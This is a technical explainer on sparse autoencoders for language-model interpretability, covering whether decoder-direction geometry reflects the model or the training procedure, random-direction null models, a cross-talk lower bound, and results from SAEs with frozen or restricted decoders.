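# Telling apart the geometry that sparse autoencoder training creates and the geometry it inherits from the model

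## Decoder directions and where their geometry can come from

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can name. It rewrites each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned set. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) trained one with 16 million directions on GPT-4's activations. Researchers have found clusters, circles and tree-like families in how SAE directions lie relative to one another, and they usually read these patterns as facts about the language model. But SAE training can also produce patterns, and the learned directions aren't labeled by which source their arrangement came from.

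### Activations and superposition

At each layer, a language model computes an activation vector for every token (a word or piece of a word). This vector is a list of *d* numbers, which can be treated as a point in *d*-dimensional space. Much interpretability work assumes that a model represents a property of the text, such as being in French, as a direction in this space. Such a direction is a *feature* of the model. Directions that an experimenter plants in synthetic data are also called features.

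A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model plausibly represents many more properties than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, the model represents the extra properties by letting directions overlap slightly. This is possible because the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *d*. The overlap causes interference, since an active feature also adds a faint signal to readouts along overlapping directions. If each feature is active on few inputs, overlapping features are rarely active together, and a nonlinearity can remove much of the remaining noise. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) develops this hypothesis using very small networks. With five features and two hidden dimensions, the network stored only two features, at right angles, when the features were always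 active. When each feature was absent 90 percent of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

### The autoencoder

The purpose of an SAE is to undo this packing. In the standard version, as Gao and colleagues write it, an activation vector *x* passes through an encoder and a decoder:

z = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

Each entry of *z* belongs to one *latent*, and there are *F* of them, normally many times *d*. A latent's row of the encoder matrix W_enc controls when it fires: the encoder takes the dot product of that row with the centred input, adds a bias, and the ReLU turns negative results into zero. The latent's column of the decoder matrix W_dec is its *decoder direction*, which enters the reconstruction x̂ in proportion to how strongly the latent fires. All *F* decoder directions together form the *dictionary*. Training adjusts both matrices and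 the biases to make the following loss small on average:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latents' activations times a constant λ, and it drives most of them to zero. Training usually fixes every decoder direction at length one. Otherwise, it could lower the penalty by shrinking *z* and lengthening the columns of W_dec, without making *z* any sparser. L0, the average number of latents active per input, measures sparsity.

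There are four common ways of enforcing sparsity:

- **ReLU with an L1 penalty** is the version above; the penalty also pulls every positive activation towards zero.
- **TopK** keeps the *k* largest values on each input and zeroes the rest, which fixes L0 at *k* and makes the penalty unnecessary.
- **BatchTopK** makes the same cut over a whole batch of inputs, keeping *k* per input on average, so that one input can use more latents than another.
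- **JumpReLU** gives each latent a threshold, passes values above it unchanged and zeroes everything below, typically with a penalty on the number of active latents.

This loss has no term for how the decoder directions lie relative to one another. Their arrangement results from training the SAE to reconstruct well with few latents, and good reconstruction does not determine it. Gao and colleagues give an extreme example in a footnote, where an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per input could reconstruct perfectly by scattering its latents densely through the whole space. Such a dictionary would have no structure. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain more generally in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory, that different sets of directions can account for the same data. Proofs that a method recovers the true directions therefore need explicit assumptions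 about how the activations arise, or extra access to the system. Nobody has shown that the activations of a real language model meet those assumptions exactly.

### What "geometry" covers

The simplest geometric quantity is the cosine between two decoder directions, which equals their dot product when both have length one. The cosine is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. Once *F* exceeds *d*, some cosines must differ from zero, so finding some overlap is not in itself a discovery. A *cluster* is a group of directions with high cosines between them.

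The *spectrum* describes the dictionary as a whole through the *d* eigenvalues of W_dec W_decᵀ, which measure how much the dictionary extends along each of *d* perpendicular axes. If every direction has length one, the eigenvalues add up to *F*, so a dictionary that fills the space evenly has every eigenvalue equal to *F*/*d*. A dictionary concentrated in a few dimensions has a few large eigenvalues and many small ones. Li and colleagues have reported both clusters and uneven spectra. People also look for *subspaces*, where a family of directions lies in or near a plane or other low-dimensional slice, and for *hierarchies*, where the directions for "dog" and "horse" are spread around the one for "animal".

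All of these properties depend only on W_dec, so they take little compute to measure. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) reports measurements of 40 published SAEs from five model families, made without model weights or activations. Such measurements leave out the encoder. A decoder direction can match a feature's direction exactly while its latent almost never fires for that feature, because other latents reach higher values and take the *k* places. A matching direction is therefore weaker evidence than a latent that detects the feature, and *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) treats the two as separate empirical claims.

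### Why the positions might matter

In *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (Apollo Research, 2024), Jake Mendel argues that superposition does not fully explain activation spaces and that the positions of features also need study. He imagines explaining an activation space to someone who must then build a working copy of it. The explanation consists of a list of 100 million features, each described in plain words, and the rule that every activation vector is a weighted sum of the features related to the input. The features can go in any nearly perpendicular arrangement, or perhaps any arrangement that respects the correlations between them. Mendel claims that even if the descriptions and the reconstruction were perfect, the copy would hold less usable information than the original, because the original positions carry structure. Providing the decoder matrix would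 repair the copy, but a giant table of numbers explains no more than the model's own weights do.

His main evidence is a finding by Engels and colleagues that representations of the days of the week lie on a circle, in calendar order. Superposition explains why directions overlap when space is limited, but not why Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday. He also cites broader evidence from UMAP plots of decoder directions, which are flat maps that keep near neighbours together. These plots show intricate patterns that random placement would not produce. In feature splitting, where a larger dictionary replaces one general latent with several specific ones, the positions of the new latents also track their meaning.

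The phrase about correlations is a bigger concession than it looks. If "correlations" means the cosines between every pair of directions, the concession covers all of the geometry, because those cosines determine the directions up to a rotation of the whole space. If it means how often features occur together, the phrase is a testable hypothesis about where the positions come from.

There is also a gap between the evidence and the conclusion, because UMAP plots and feature splitting are observations about SAE dictionaries. They are evidence about the model only if SAE training did not create the pattern. Splitting in particular varies with *F*, which the experimenter chooses. Mendel himself gives an example of how a pattern could mislead. Suppose every sentence on the internet were a point in a space where distance equals difference in meaning. Sentences about blue boats would lie near other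 sentences about boats and near others about blue things. Clusters would appear because the world and the dataset contain them, whether or not clusters are the right way to describe the space, and SAE training would find them to the extent that it resembles clustering.

### Two counterfactuals

Take some pattern in a dictionary, say a tight cluster of latents for legal language. Two questions bear on its origin:

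1. If the model changed and the training procedure stayed the same, would the pattern go?
2. If the training procedure changed and the model stayed the same, would the pattern go?

Geometry in the decoder directions is *inherited* if it comes from the model's representations and *induced* if it comes from the training procedure. The training procedure includes everything on the SAE's side: the initial decoder directions, the rule for their length, the sparsity rule, the dictionary size and the random seed.

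| After a change of model | After a change of procedure | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern goes | Pattern stays | Inherited from the model |
| Pattern stays | Pattern goes | Induced by SAE training |
| Pattern goes | Pattern goes | An interaction of the two |
| Pattern stays | Pattern stays | The input text, or a property of any large set of directions |

Neither question can be answered from a single trained SAE, because its geometry formed with both the model and the training procedure in place. Measuring the same dictionary more finely does not help, because separating their effects requires results from other runs. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* used 40 published dictionaries to check whether a measurement carries over to real SAEs. To study cause and effect, it used 400 small networks trained from scratch with controlled loss, width, number of features per dimension and sparsity.

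If a pattern survives when the model is replaced, SAE training may have created it, but the strength of that evidence depends on the replacement. Another trained language model has probably learned from similar text and may have similar features, so the pattern could still be inherited. A copy of the model with random weights removes everything the model learned, but it still receives the same text. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used such copies in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They also added a stricter control that replaces each token's vector with fresh random noise, so that even a repeated word has no consistent vector. Comparing two SAEs trained on the same model has a similar weakness. If they differ only in their seed, they share a sparsity rule, and a pattern common to both may come from that rule.

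### What the text supplies

Text has structure before any model processes it. Some words are far more frequent than others, and certain words tend to appear together. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, measured how much geometry this structure alone can produce. They cut Wikipedia text into chunks and recorded which of 10,000 common words each chunk contains. Then they trained a small autoencoder to compress these lists into *m* dimensions and reconstruct them. The task doesn't involve grammar, word order or next-word prediction.

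With *m* = 200, the directions for the words clustered by meaning, such as verbs, proper names and sports. The clusters weakened at *m* = 800 but returned when training penalised large weights. The directions for the twelve months formed a circle. January occurs with February and December more often than with August, and a principal component analysis of the raw word lists yields the circle without any network. If "December" and "Christmas" tend to occur together, an overlap between their directions helps to reconstruct both, and a network with limited dimensions or limited weights can use this. Elhage and colleagues had seen a milder form of the effect in their toy models, where correlated features took perpendicular directions when there were enough dimensions and neighbouring directions when there were not.

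This partly answers Mendel. Co-occurrence can produce calendar order, the part of the evidence that superposition seemed least able to explain. But this does not show that the circles in language models arose this way, or that the models make no use of them.

An untrained network can pass such structure on. Heap and colleagues argue this for a single layer by supposing that the input is *x* = *Dz* plus noise, where *z* is sparse and the columns of *D* are its directions. Multiplying by any weight matrix *W* gives *Wx* = (*WD*)*z* plus transformed noise, which is the same sparse *z* with new directions, *WD*. An SAE trained on the output therefore still has sparse structure to find, even if *W* is untrained. Because real networks are not linear, Heap and colleagues also ran data through small random networks with a ReLU. The outputs were relatively easy to reconstruct sparsely even when the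 inputs were structureless Gaussian noise, which suggests that a random network may also add sparsity. They leave open which effect dominates in random transformers.

A pattern that reaches the SAE this way passes through the model's activations, so it is technically also inherited. But the model didn't learn it, and it isn't evidence of anything the model computes. In a trained model, such patterns are harder to separate from learned ones, because the model learned its features from the same text statistics.

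Co-occurrence does not explain all geometry. Prieto and colleagues also trained a network to predict the direction from one American city to another, using data in which each pair of cities appeared only once, so no pair was more frequent than any other. Linear probes could still recover the cities' coordinates from the network's vectors, with an R² of 0.98 on cities held out from fitting the probes. The task produced this layout, because a network that represents coordinates can easily compare positions. Prieto and colleagues propose checking each recognisable shape against real patterns of co-occurrence, but they leave separating task-driven geometry from co-occurrence geometry in realistic models to future work.

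### When the procedure reshapes something real

A pattern can fail both tests, disappearing when either the model or the procedure changes. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains why. Each sparsity rule limits the shape of the region in which a latent can fire. With ReLU or JumpReLU, the region is a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary, which suits concepts that a flat boundary can separate. With TopK, whether a latent fires also depends on the other latents' values, and the region is a union of pyramid-like wedges, which suits concepts that differ in angle. Because *k* is the same for every input, TopK also suits concepts that all take up the same number of dimensions, but a model may well have some that need one and others that need two or more. In the paper's experiments on synthetic data and real activations, SAEs missed concepts that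 did not fit the assumptions of their type.

An SAE represents concepts as directions, so each of its reconstructions lies in a cone, the set of non-negative combinations of a few directions (*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, 2026). A method that treats concepts as points would instead reconstruct inside a bounded polytope. If the model's activations contain a circle, the SAE can cover it with a fan of decoder directions in the circle's plane. The fan exists because of the model's circle and takes its plane from it, but the number of directions and their angles can depend on the SAE's dictionary size and sparsity rule.

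No fixed percentage of such a pattern belongs to the model, just as no fixed share of a rectangle's area is due to its width. A claim about one part of the pattern is easier to test. For example, "these latents lie near a common plane" and "there are seven of them, evenly spaced" describe the same fan, but the first could remain true after a change of sparsity rule that makes the second false.

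## What a decoder with random directions looks like

Both tests in the previous section start with a pattern, such as a tight cluster, and are used to find its source. But even a large set of directions with no pattern has overlaps and near neighbours, and a clustering program will sort it into groups. A researcher therefore needs to compare the trained dictionary with a *null model*, a specified way of generating directions that lack the structure in question. Null models differ in how much of the real dictionary they preserve, and the choice of model can change the conclusion.

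### Directions spread evenly over the sphere

The simplest null model draws each direction uniformly from the unit sphere in *d* dimensions. To do this, a program draws *d* independent normal random numbers and divides the vector by its length. This null model is *isotropic*, meaning that every direction is equally likely. It keeps only *F*, *d* and the unit length. Superposition alone would lead one to expect roughly this geometry, as in the Apollo Research post.

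To find the typical cosine between two such directions, rotate the space so that the first one lies along the first axis. The cosine is then just the first coordinate of the second direction. The squares of its *d* coordinates add up to one and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/*d*. The cosine itself averages zero, because positive and negative values are equally likely. Its standard deviation is therefore 1/√*d*. The full distribution, which Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, use to study large sets of random directions, has a density proportional to

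(1 − c²)^((d−3)/2), for a cosine c between −1 and 1.

For large *d*, this distribution is close to normal. In a dictionary with *F* = 16,384 directions in *d* = 768 dimensions, the width of the smallest GPT-2 model, the standard deviation is 0.036, so about 95 percent of pairs have cosines between −0.07 and 0.07.

A cosine of 0.15 is then about four standard deviations from zero, which is very unusual for any given pair. But each direction has 16,383 possible partners. The chance that one random partner exceeds a cosine *t* is roughly exp(−*dt*²/2), apart from a factor that changes slowly. The expected number of partners above *t* is *F* times this, and it falls to one at

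t ≈ √(2 ln F / d).

In the example, this gives a best match of about 0.16, so a nearest neighbour at 0.15 is not evidence of structure. The formula slightly overestimates the best match because it drops the slowly varying factor. The exact density gives a median of 0.14. The closest pair in the whole dictionary is the best of about *F*²/2 pairs, which doubles the logarithm and raises the cosine to about 0.2.

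These values grow quickly as *d* shrinks. Cai and colleagues calculate that a cosine as large as 0.615 can arise by chance among only 50 random directions in 30 dimensions.

Subspaces have a similar baseline. Suppose two groups of latents span subspaces of dimension *p* and *q*. A common way to compare them is to average the squared cosines of their principal angles, which pair up the closest directions in the two subspaces. If the subspaces are random, the squared cosines add up to *pq*/*d* on average. There are min(*p*, *q*) angles, so the expected mean squared cosine is max(*p*, *q*)/*d*. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies this baseline to clusters of latents from different training seeds. The mean for GPT-2 was 0.683, not far above the 0.592 expected for unrelated subspaces, because the cluster spanned 455 of the 768 dimensions. The mean for Qwen-2.5-7B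 was lower, at 0.358, but much further above its baseline of 0.041.

Random directions can also reproduce recognisable shapes. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* re-examines a finding that categories of animal form a simplex (a triangle, a tetrahedron or the equivalent in more dimensions) in a language model's vector space. Completely random concepts also formed simplices. So did random, untrained versions of the vectors that a model uses to score possible next tokens, after a whitening step that gives the vectors equal spread along every axis. The number of dimensions explains most of this. Any four points that don't share a plane are the corners of a tetrahedron. Similarly, almost any set of up to *d* + 1 points in *d* dimensions forms a simplex, so in 768 dimensions this is true of almost any set of up to 769 points.

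### The same directions in fewer dimensions

If the 16,384 random directions are confined to a 50-dimensional subspace of the same 768-dimensional space, the standard deviation of the cosine between two of them rises to 1/√50, or 0.14. The directions are still uniform within the subspace, so they contain no clusters, families or circles.

The formula for the best match needs a correction here, because the normal curve overstates how often large cosines occur. It would give 0.62. Using (1 − *t*²)^(*d*/2) in place of exp(−*dt*²/2), which follows the exact density more closely, gives

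t ≈ √(1 − F^(−2/d)),

or about 0.57. Cai and colleagues prove a limit of this form for the closest pair, with 4 in place of 2 in the exponent. In 768 dimensions, the two versions of the formula agree to two decimal places.

| For 16,384 random directions | In 768 dimensions | In 50 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the cosine | 0.036 | 0.14 |
| Best match for one direction, by formula | 0.16 | 0.57 |
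| Best match for one direction, exact median | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Closest pair in the dictionary | about 0.2 | about 0.7 |
| Neighbours of one direction above cosine 0.3 | none | about 260 |

Suppose a researcher compares the second dictionary with isotropic directions in 768 dimensions. Its nearest neighbours have cosines around 0.5, compared with 0.16 expected by chance, and each direction has hundreds of neighbours when none are expected. The researcher would be right to reject the null model, because the directions are not spread evenly over 768 dimensions, but wrong to conclude from this that they form clusters. The dictionary extends further along some axes than others (*anisotropy*), and that alone produces every number in the right-hand column.

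Cai and colleagues base a formal test of isotropy on the smallest angle in a sample, and their simulations show the same thing. In one case, they sampled from a five-dimensional normal distribution whose coordinates have pairwise correlations of 0.9. This distribution forms a single elongated cloud with no clusters, yet the test rejected isotropy in more than 99 percent of 2,000 simulations.

The activations of real language models are anisotropic, which has affected a published result about SAEs. Gurnee found that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction changed GPT-2's next-token predictions much more than moving the same distance in an isotropic random direction, which made the SAE's errors look abnormal. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) confirms this gap, but also tests random directions that follow the covariance of the activations. These generally changed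 the predictions by an amount closer to the SAE's. The two amounts were nearly the same at layer 6, though results at other layers varied considerably. At least some of the apparent abnormality came from comparing the SAE's errors with directions along which real activations hardly vary.

The same caution applies to Qwen's subspace score of 0.358. If both clusters include the few axes along which the activations vary most, they will overlap more than two isotropic subspaces would, even if they share nothing else.

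### Null models that keep the anisotropy

A stricter null model draws random directions only from the subspace where the activations vary most. *SteerCheck* (2026) uses one to audit steering directions, which an experimenter adds to a model's activations to change its behaviour. It draws directions uniformly from the span of the activations' top eight principal components, but this treats all eight as equal and ignores the rest.

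The *covariance-matched* null model draws random vectors from a normal distribution with mean zero and the activations' estimated covariance matrix Σ, then scales each vector to length one. This keeps the relative sizes of all the axes, so the vectors vary most along the axes where the activations do. A normal distribution with mean zero has no structure beyond its covariance, so this removes clusters, circles and anything else that a covariance matrix cannot express.

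The typical cosine between two of these draws depends on the eigenvalues λ of Σ. Before scaling, the squared dot product averages Σᵢλᵢ² and the squared length averages Σᵢλᵢ. The squared cosine is therefore roughly one divided by

PR = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ².

This quantity, the *participation ratio*, is an effective number of dimensions and replaces *d* in the 1/√*d* rule. It equals *d* if all the eigenvalues are the same and approaches 1 if one dominates.

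Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, reports participation ratios for several chat models, and some are very small:

| Model | Participation ratio | Null model's 95th percentile for the cosine | Participation ratio after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 43 | 0.26 | 94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 0.90 | 89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.0 | 0.995 | 39 |

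For Qwen, two unrelated draws can easily have a cosine of 0.99 because of *massive activations*, a few coordinates with values far larger than the rest. One coordinate carries 59 percent of the variance in Qwen and 32 percent in Llama, compared with 1.4 percent in OLMo. When one coordinate dominates, almost every random draw points along the same axis, so hardly any real pattern could stand out. Reblitz-Richardson divides each coordinate by its standard deviation before computing both the directions and the null model. This makes the test usable again, but it now measures cosines in the rescaled space rather than between the original decoder directions.

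Rescaling doesn't always help. Reblitz-Richardson tested a known positive case, a family of directions for moral content, at the token just before OLMo's answer begins by projecting each direction onto the span of its own family. The directions scored between 0.40 and 0.47, below the 95th percentile for random directions, which was 0.557. No single coordinate dominated, and rescaling lowered the threshold only to 0.52. The activations at that token have few effective dimensions, about 15. When there are so few, a direction that fails to beat the null model may still belong to the family, so this kind of test needs a known positive case to show that it can detect membership.

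Random directions matched to the covariance of the activations could be far more concentrated than the decoder directions of any real dictionary. The covariance gives more weight to features that are often or strongly active, but a dictionary contains each latent's direction once, however often the latent fires. An axis with massive activations might need only a handful of latents out of thousands.

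A researcher can avoid this by replacing Σ with the dictionary's own covariance, W_dec W_decᵀ/*F*. This roughly preserves the dictionary's spectrum, so the comparison shows whether its neighbours are closer than the spectrum implies. The test becomes somewhat less sensitive, because a few large, tight clusters would produce large eigenvalues of their own, and the null model would reproduce them and hide part of the effect.

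*SteerCheck* has a similar difficulty with the null model it preregistered as its strictest. The paper computes a steering direction by averaging the differences between paired activations, and this null model flips the sign of each difference at random. This is meant to remove the consistent link to a label while keeping the data and the calculation the same, but the resulting directions can still align with the original one.

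Other null models start from the trained dictionary and scramble it. *Shuffling coordinates* permutes the values of each of the *d* coordinates among the latents, then rescales each latent to unit length. Before the rescaling, each coordinate keeps its distribution of values, including any massive ones, but the shuffle destroys the relationships between coordinates. Reblitz-Richardson applies this kind of shuffle to activations to see how many effective dimensions they would have if their coordinates were unrelated. The result depends on the coordinate system, because a high-variance direction survives the shuffle if it lies along one coordinate but not if it is spread over many.

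*Rotation* multiplies every decoder direction by the same random orthogonal matrix. This preserves all cosines, clusters and eigenvalues, so it can't test whether clusters exist. It can test whether the dictionary is aligned with something external, such as the model's coordinates or, with further precautions, a dictionary from another seed. *Shuffling labels* keeps the directions fixed and randomly reassigns their descriptions. It tests whether latents with related meanings lie closer together than latents in general.

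| Null model | Keeps | Destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform on the sphere | Number of directions, dimension, length | All other structure |
| Uniform in the top principal components | The subspace with most of the variance | Unequal variance within it, and everything outside it |
| Matched to the activations' covariance | Relative variance along every axis | Clusters, circles, other structure beyond covariance |
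| Matched to the dictionary's covariance | Approximately, the dictionary's spectrum | Closeness that the spectrum does not imply |
| Shuffled coordinates | The values in each coordinate, before rescaling | Relationships between coordinates |
| Random rotation | All cosines and the whole spectrum | Alignment with anything outside the dictionary |
| Shuffled labels | All the directions | The link between position and meaning |

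### The cross-talk floor

Another way to judge a dictionary is by how well a linear readout can separate its directions. Suppose an activation vector is a weighted sum of decoder directions v₁, …, v_F. To recover the weight of direction vᵢ, a linear readout takes the dot product of the activation with some vector gᵢ, scaled so that gᵢ·vᵢ = 1. Every other active direction vⱼ then leaks into the result in proportion to gᵢ·vⱼ. This leakage is *cross-talk*. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* gives a lower limit for its mean square over all pairs:

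W = (F − d) / (d(F − 1)).

In the example with 768 dimensions, W is 0.00124, so a typical leak is at least 0.035. Researchers have taken closeness to this lower bound as evidence that training finds an efficient arrangement.

A short proof shows what closeness to the floor measures. Let S = W_dec W_decᵀ, and assume the directions span the space. The *leverage* of direction vᵢ is hᵢ = vᵢᵀ S⁻¹ vᵢ. It measures how hard it is to reproduce vᵢ from the other directions. It is 1 if they cannot reproduce vᵢ at all, and close to 0 if they can do so with small weights.

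1. The total squared cross-talk into readout gᵢ is gᵢᵀ S gᵢ − 1, because the sum over all directions is gᵢᵀ S gᵢ and direction vᵢ itself contributes 1.
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, 1 = (gᵢ·vᵢ)² ≤ (gᵢᵀ S gᵢ) hᵢ. The cross-talk is therefore at least 1/hᵢ − 1, and the readout gᵢ = S⁻¹vᵢ/hᵢ achieves this.
3. The leverages add up to *d*, because their sum is the trace of S⁻¹S, the *d*-dimensional identity matrix.
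4. When *F* positive numbers have a fixed sum *d*, the sum of their reciprocals is at least *F*²/*d*, and it equals *F*²/*d* only if all the numbers are the same.

Adding up the cross-talk for all *F* readouts and dividing by the *F*(*F* − 1) pairs gives the floor W. The ratio of the lowest achievable cross-talk to the floor is

R = d / (F(F − d)) × (Σᵢ 1/hᵢ − F),

and it equals 1 exactly when every direction has the same leverage, *d*/*F*.

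The proof does not involve features or learning. A random dictionary has nearly even leverage in high dimensions because no direction has a systematic advantage. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* reports ratios *R* between 1.0000 and 1.0005 for seven random dictionaries with the same shapes as published ones, with *F* between 4.5 and 85.3 times *d*. Smaller random dictionaries are less even. With 100 random directions in 50 dimensions, the ratio was 1.0187, and the excess over 1 roughly halved each time both numbers doubled, bringing the ratio to 1.0025 in 400 dimensions. At the size of a real SAE, a dictionary that had learned nothing would therefore have a ratio near 1.

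A dictionary can reach the floor exactly and still be useless. One example repeats the *d* coordinate axes *k* times, so that W_dec = [I I … I] and *F* = *kd*. Then S is *k* times the identity and every leverage is 1/*k*, which equals *d*/*F*, so the ratio is exactly 1. But each direction has *k* − 1 duplicates, and no readout could determine which of the *k* latents was active.

The ratio is also largely insensitive to anisotropy. Any invertible linear map changes the directions and S together, so the leverages stay the same. The directions confined to 50 dimensions would therefore be close to the floor for a 50-dimensional space. Rescaling every direction to unit length after the map does change the leverages somewhat, because they depend on column length. For covariance-matched directions in 768 dimensions with a participation ratio of 50, a leading-order estimate puts R a few percent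 above 1, even without clusters. If a trained dictionary is a few percent above isotropic random codes, its spectrum alone could therefore explain the difference.

All these values assume the best linear readout for each dictionary. A simpler choice is to use each decoder direction as its own readout, gᵢ = vᵢ. The cross-talk is then the set of plain cosines between directions, which are the off-diagonal entries of the Gram matrix W_decᵀ W_dec. For random directions the mean squared cosine is 1/*d*, so the ratio to the floor is

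(1/d) / W = (F − 1) / (F − d).

With *d* = 768 and *F* = 16,384, this ratio is 1.049, or about 5 percent above the floor. The best readout would bring the same dictionary almost exactly to the floor. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* reports the same pattern for 2,048 random directions in 128 dimensions, where the ratio is 1.0662 for the plain cosines and 1.0010 for the best readout.

With plain cosines, a dictionary reaches the floor only if all *d* eigenvalues of S are equal, so this version of the ratio measures how even the spectrum is and is highly sensitive to anisotropy. The 16,384 directions confined to 50 dimensions have a mean squared cosine of 0.02, about 16 times the floor for 768 dimensions, even though their leverage within those 50 dimensions is almost perfectly even.

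## Initial directions that training barely moves, and dead latents

Most SAEs start training from one of the random dictionaries described above. A decoder direction that training never changes is still random at the end, and one that training changes only partly keeps some of its initial direction. Some of a trained dictionary's geometry may therefore come from its random initialization.

### How a decoder starts

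SAE training usually starts from the isotropic null model. The SAEs in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* start this way, with the encoder set to the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent's encoder row points the same way as its decoder direction. Training then updates the two matrices separately. Gao and colleagues used the same initialization and found that it substantially lowered reconstruction error on GPT-2.

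*Kaiming initialization* draws every weight at random with a variance that depends on the layer's size. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses it for both matrices. After scaling, the decoder directions are again close to isotropic. But if the two matrices are drawn independently, a latent's encoder row is unrelated to its decoder direction. The latent then fires on inputs where its decoder direction is as likely to increase the error as to reduce it. This probably explains why the transposed start works better.

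Other schemes base the starting directions on the data. An experimenter can use sampled activation vectors, draw from a normal distribution with the activations' covariance, or project random directions onto the axes along which the activations vary most. A dictionary that starts this way is anisotropic before training. If some of that anisotropy survives, an experimenter who compares the trained dictionary with isotropic directions will count it as learned structure.

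### When a latent receives no gradient

Write e = x − x̂ for the reconstruction error, vᵢ for the decoder direction of latent *i*, wᵢ for its encoder row and zᵢ for its activation. For the squared error on one input, the gradients are

∂L/∂vᵢ = −2 zᵢ e

∂L/∂wᵢ = −2 (e·vᵢ)(x − b_pre) if the latent is active, and 0 otherwise.

Both are zero when zᵢ = 0. An L1 penalty also has no gradient for an inactive latent, so a latent that never fires keeps its starting direction exactly. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, changes only the vector's length, and rescaling to length one undoes that.

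If a latent fires for a while and then stops, it keeps roughly the direction it had when it stopped. Adam, the usual optimizer, averages recent gradients, so the direction drifts for a few dozen more steps and then stays still.

When a latent fires, the first formula adds a multiple of the error to its decoder direction, so the direction turns towards whatever the SAE reconstructs badly on the inputs where the latent is active. How far it turns over a training run has to be measured.

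### Decoders that cannot learn

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, approached this question by training SAEs that could not freely learn their directions. Besides a synthetic experiment, they compared normal SAEs with three restricted versions on the activations of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B:

- With a **frozen decoder**, the decoder directions stay at their random start and only the rest of the SAE learns.
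- With a **soft-frozen decoder**, each direction can move, but the program projects it back whenever its cosine with its start falls below 0.8.
- With a **frozen encoder**, the encoder rows stay random, while the decoder and the activation thresholds learn.

Each SAE had 32 latents per dimension (73,728 for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama) and was trained on 500 million tokens. The table shows their results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma with an L0 of 160, including two runs with tighter limits on the soft-frozen decoder.

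| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained normally | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder within cosine 0.8 of its start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Decoder within cosine 0.9 of its start | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| Decoder within cosine 0.95 of its start | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| Decoder frozen, matched to the activations' covariance | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Decoder frozen, isotropic | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
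| Encoder frozen, isotropic | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

*Explained variance* is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures. The probing test picks the single latent that best indicates a concept, such as positive sentiment, and measures how accurately that latent predicts the concept. Guessing scores 0.5. The editing test swaps latent values between, for example, "Paris" and "Tokyo". An edit scores well if it changes the model's output for Paris's country to Japan without also changing its output for the language spoken there.

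Korznikov and colleagues also tested automatic interpretation. One language model described a latent using the text that activates it most strongly, and a second used the description to predict where else the latent fires. The normal SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88, where 0.5 is chance. They conclude that good scores on these metrics are not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful directions.

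Normal SAEs beat the restricted versions more consistently than this summary suggests. Korznikov and colleagues ran 30 comparisons per metric, covering three model layers, two SAE types and five restricted versions, with three seeds each. Normal SAEs were significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on probing in 21 and on editing in 20. With three seeds, a test can easily miss a real difference, so the other comparisons don't show that the two perform equally well. The soft-frozen decoder best supports their case, since it was never significantly worse than normal SAEs at editing.

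The editing scores on Llama barely distinguish good SAEs from bad ones. One frozen SAE failed completely, with an explained variance of 0.000 and a probing score of 0.500, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the normal SAE. The test separates them much better at layer 12 of Gemma, where the normal SAE scored 0.72. There, the SAE with a soft-frozen decoder scored about as well as the normal one, and the frozen SAEs scored worse.

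### What random directions can reconstruct

An explained variance of 0.43 from isotropic random directions may sound as if the directions had captured something about Gemma. A rough calculation shows that they needn't have. Take any activation vector of length one, and let cᵢ be its cosine with random direction vᵢ. Pick the *k* directions with the largest cosines, and add them up with weights proportional to cᵢ. Each contributes a part along the activation and a part in a random perpendicular direction. The parts along the activation add up directly, while the random parts mostly cancel. With the best overall scale, the reconstruction explains a share

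S / (1 + S), where S is the sum of the *k* squared cosines.

For Gemma, with 160 directions out of 73,728 in 2,304 dimensions, S is about 0.69 and the share is 0.41. For Llama, with 160 out of 131,072 in 4,096 dimensions, the share is 0.30. The measured values for isotropic frozen decoders were 0.40 to 0.46 for Gemma and 0.27 to 0.29 for Llama. The calculation makes no assumption about the activations, so it would give the same result for pure noise. Relatedly, Gao and colleagues note that with their initialization, a TopK SAE of infinite width is already optimal before training.

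Matching the frozen directions to the covariance of the activations raised the explained variance for Gemma from 0.43 to 0.57. This improvement comes from the activations' anisotropy, the only structure this null model preserves. Reaching 0.85 required learned directions.

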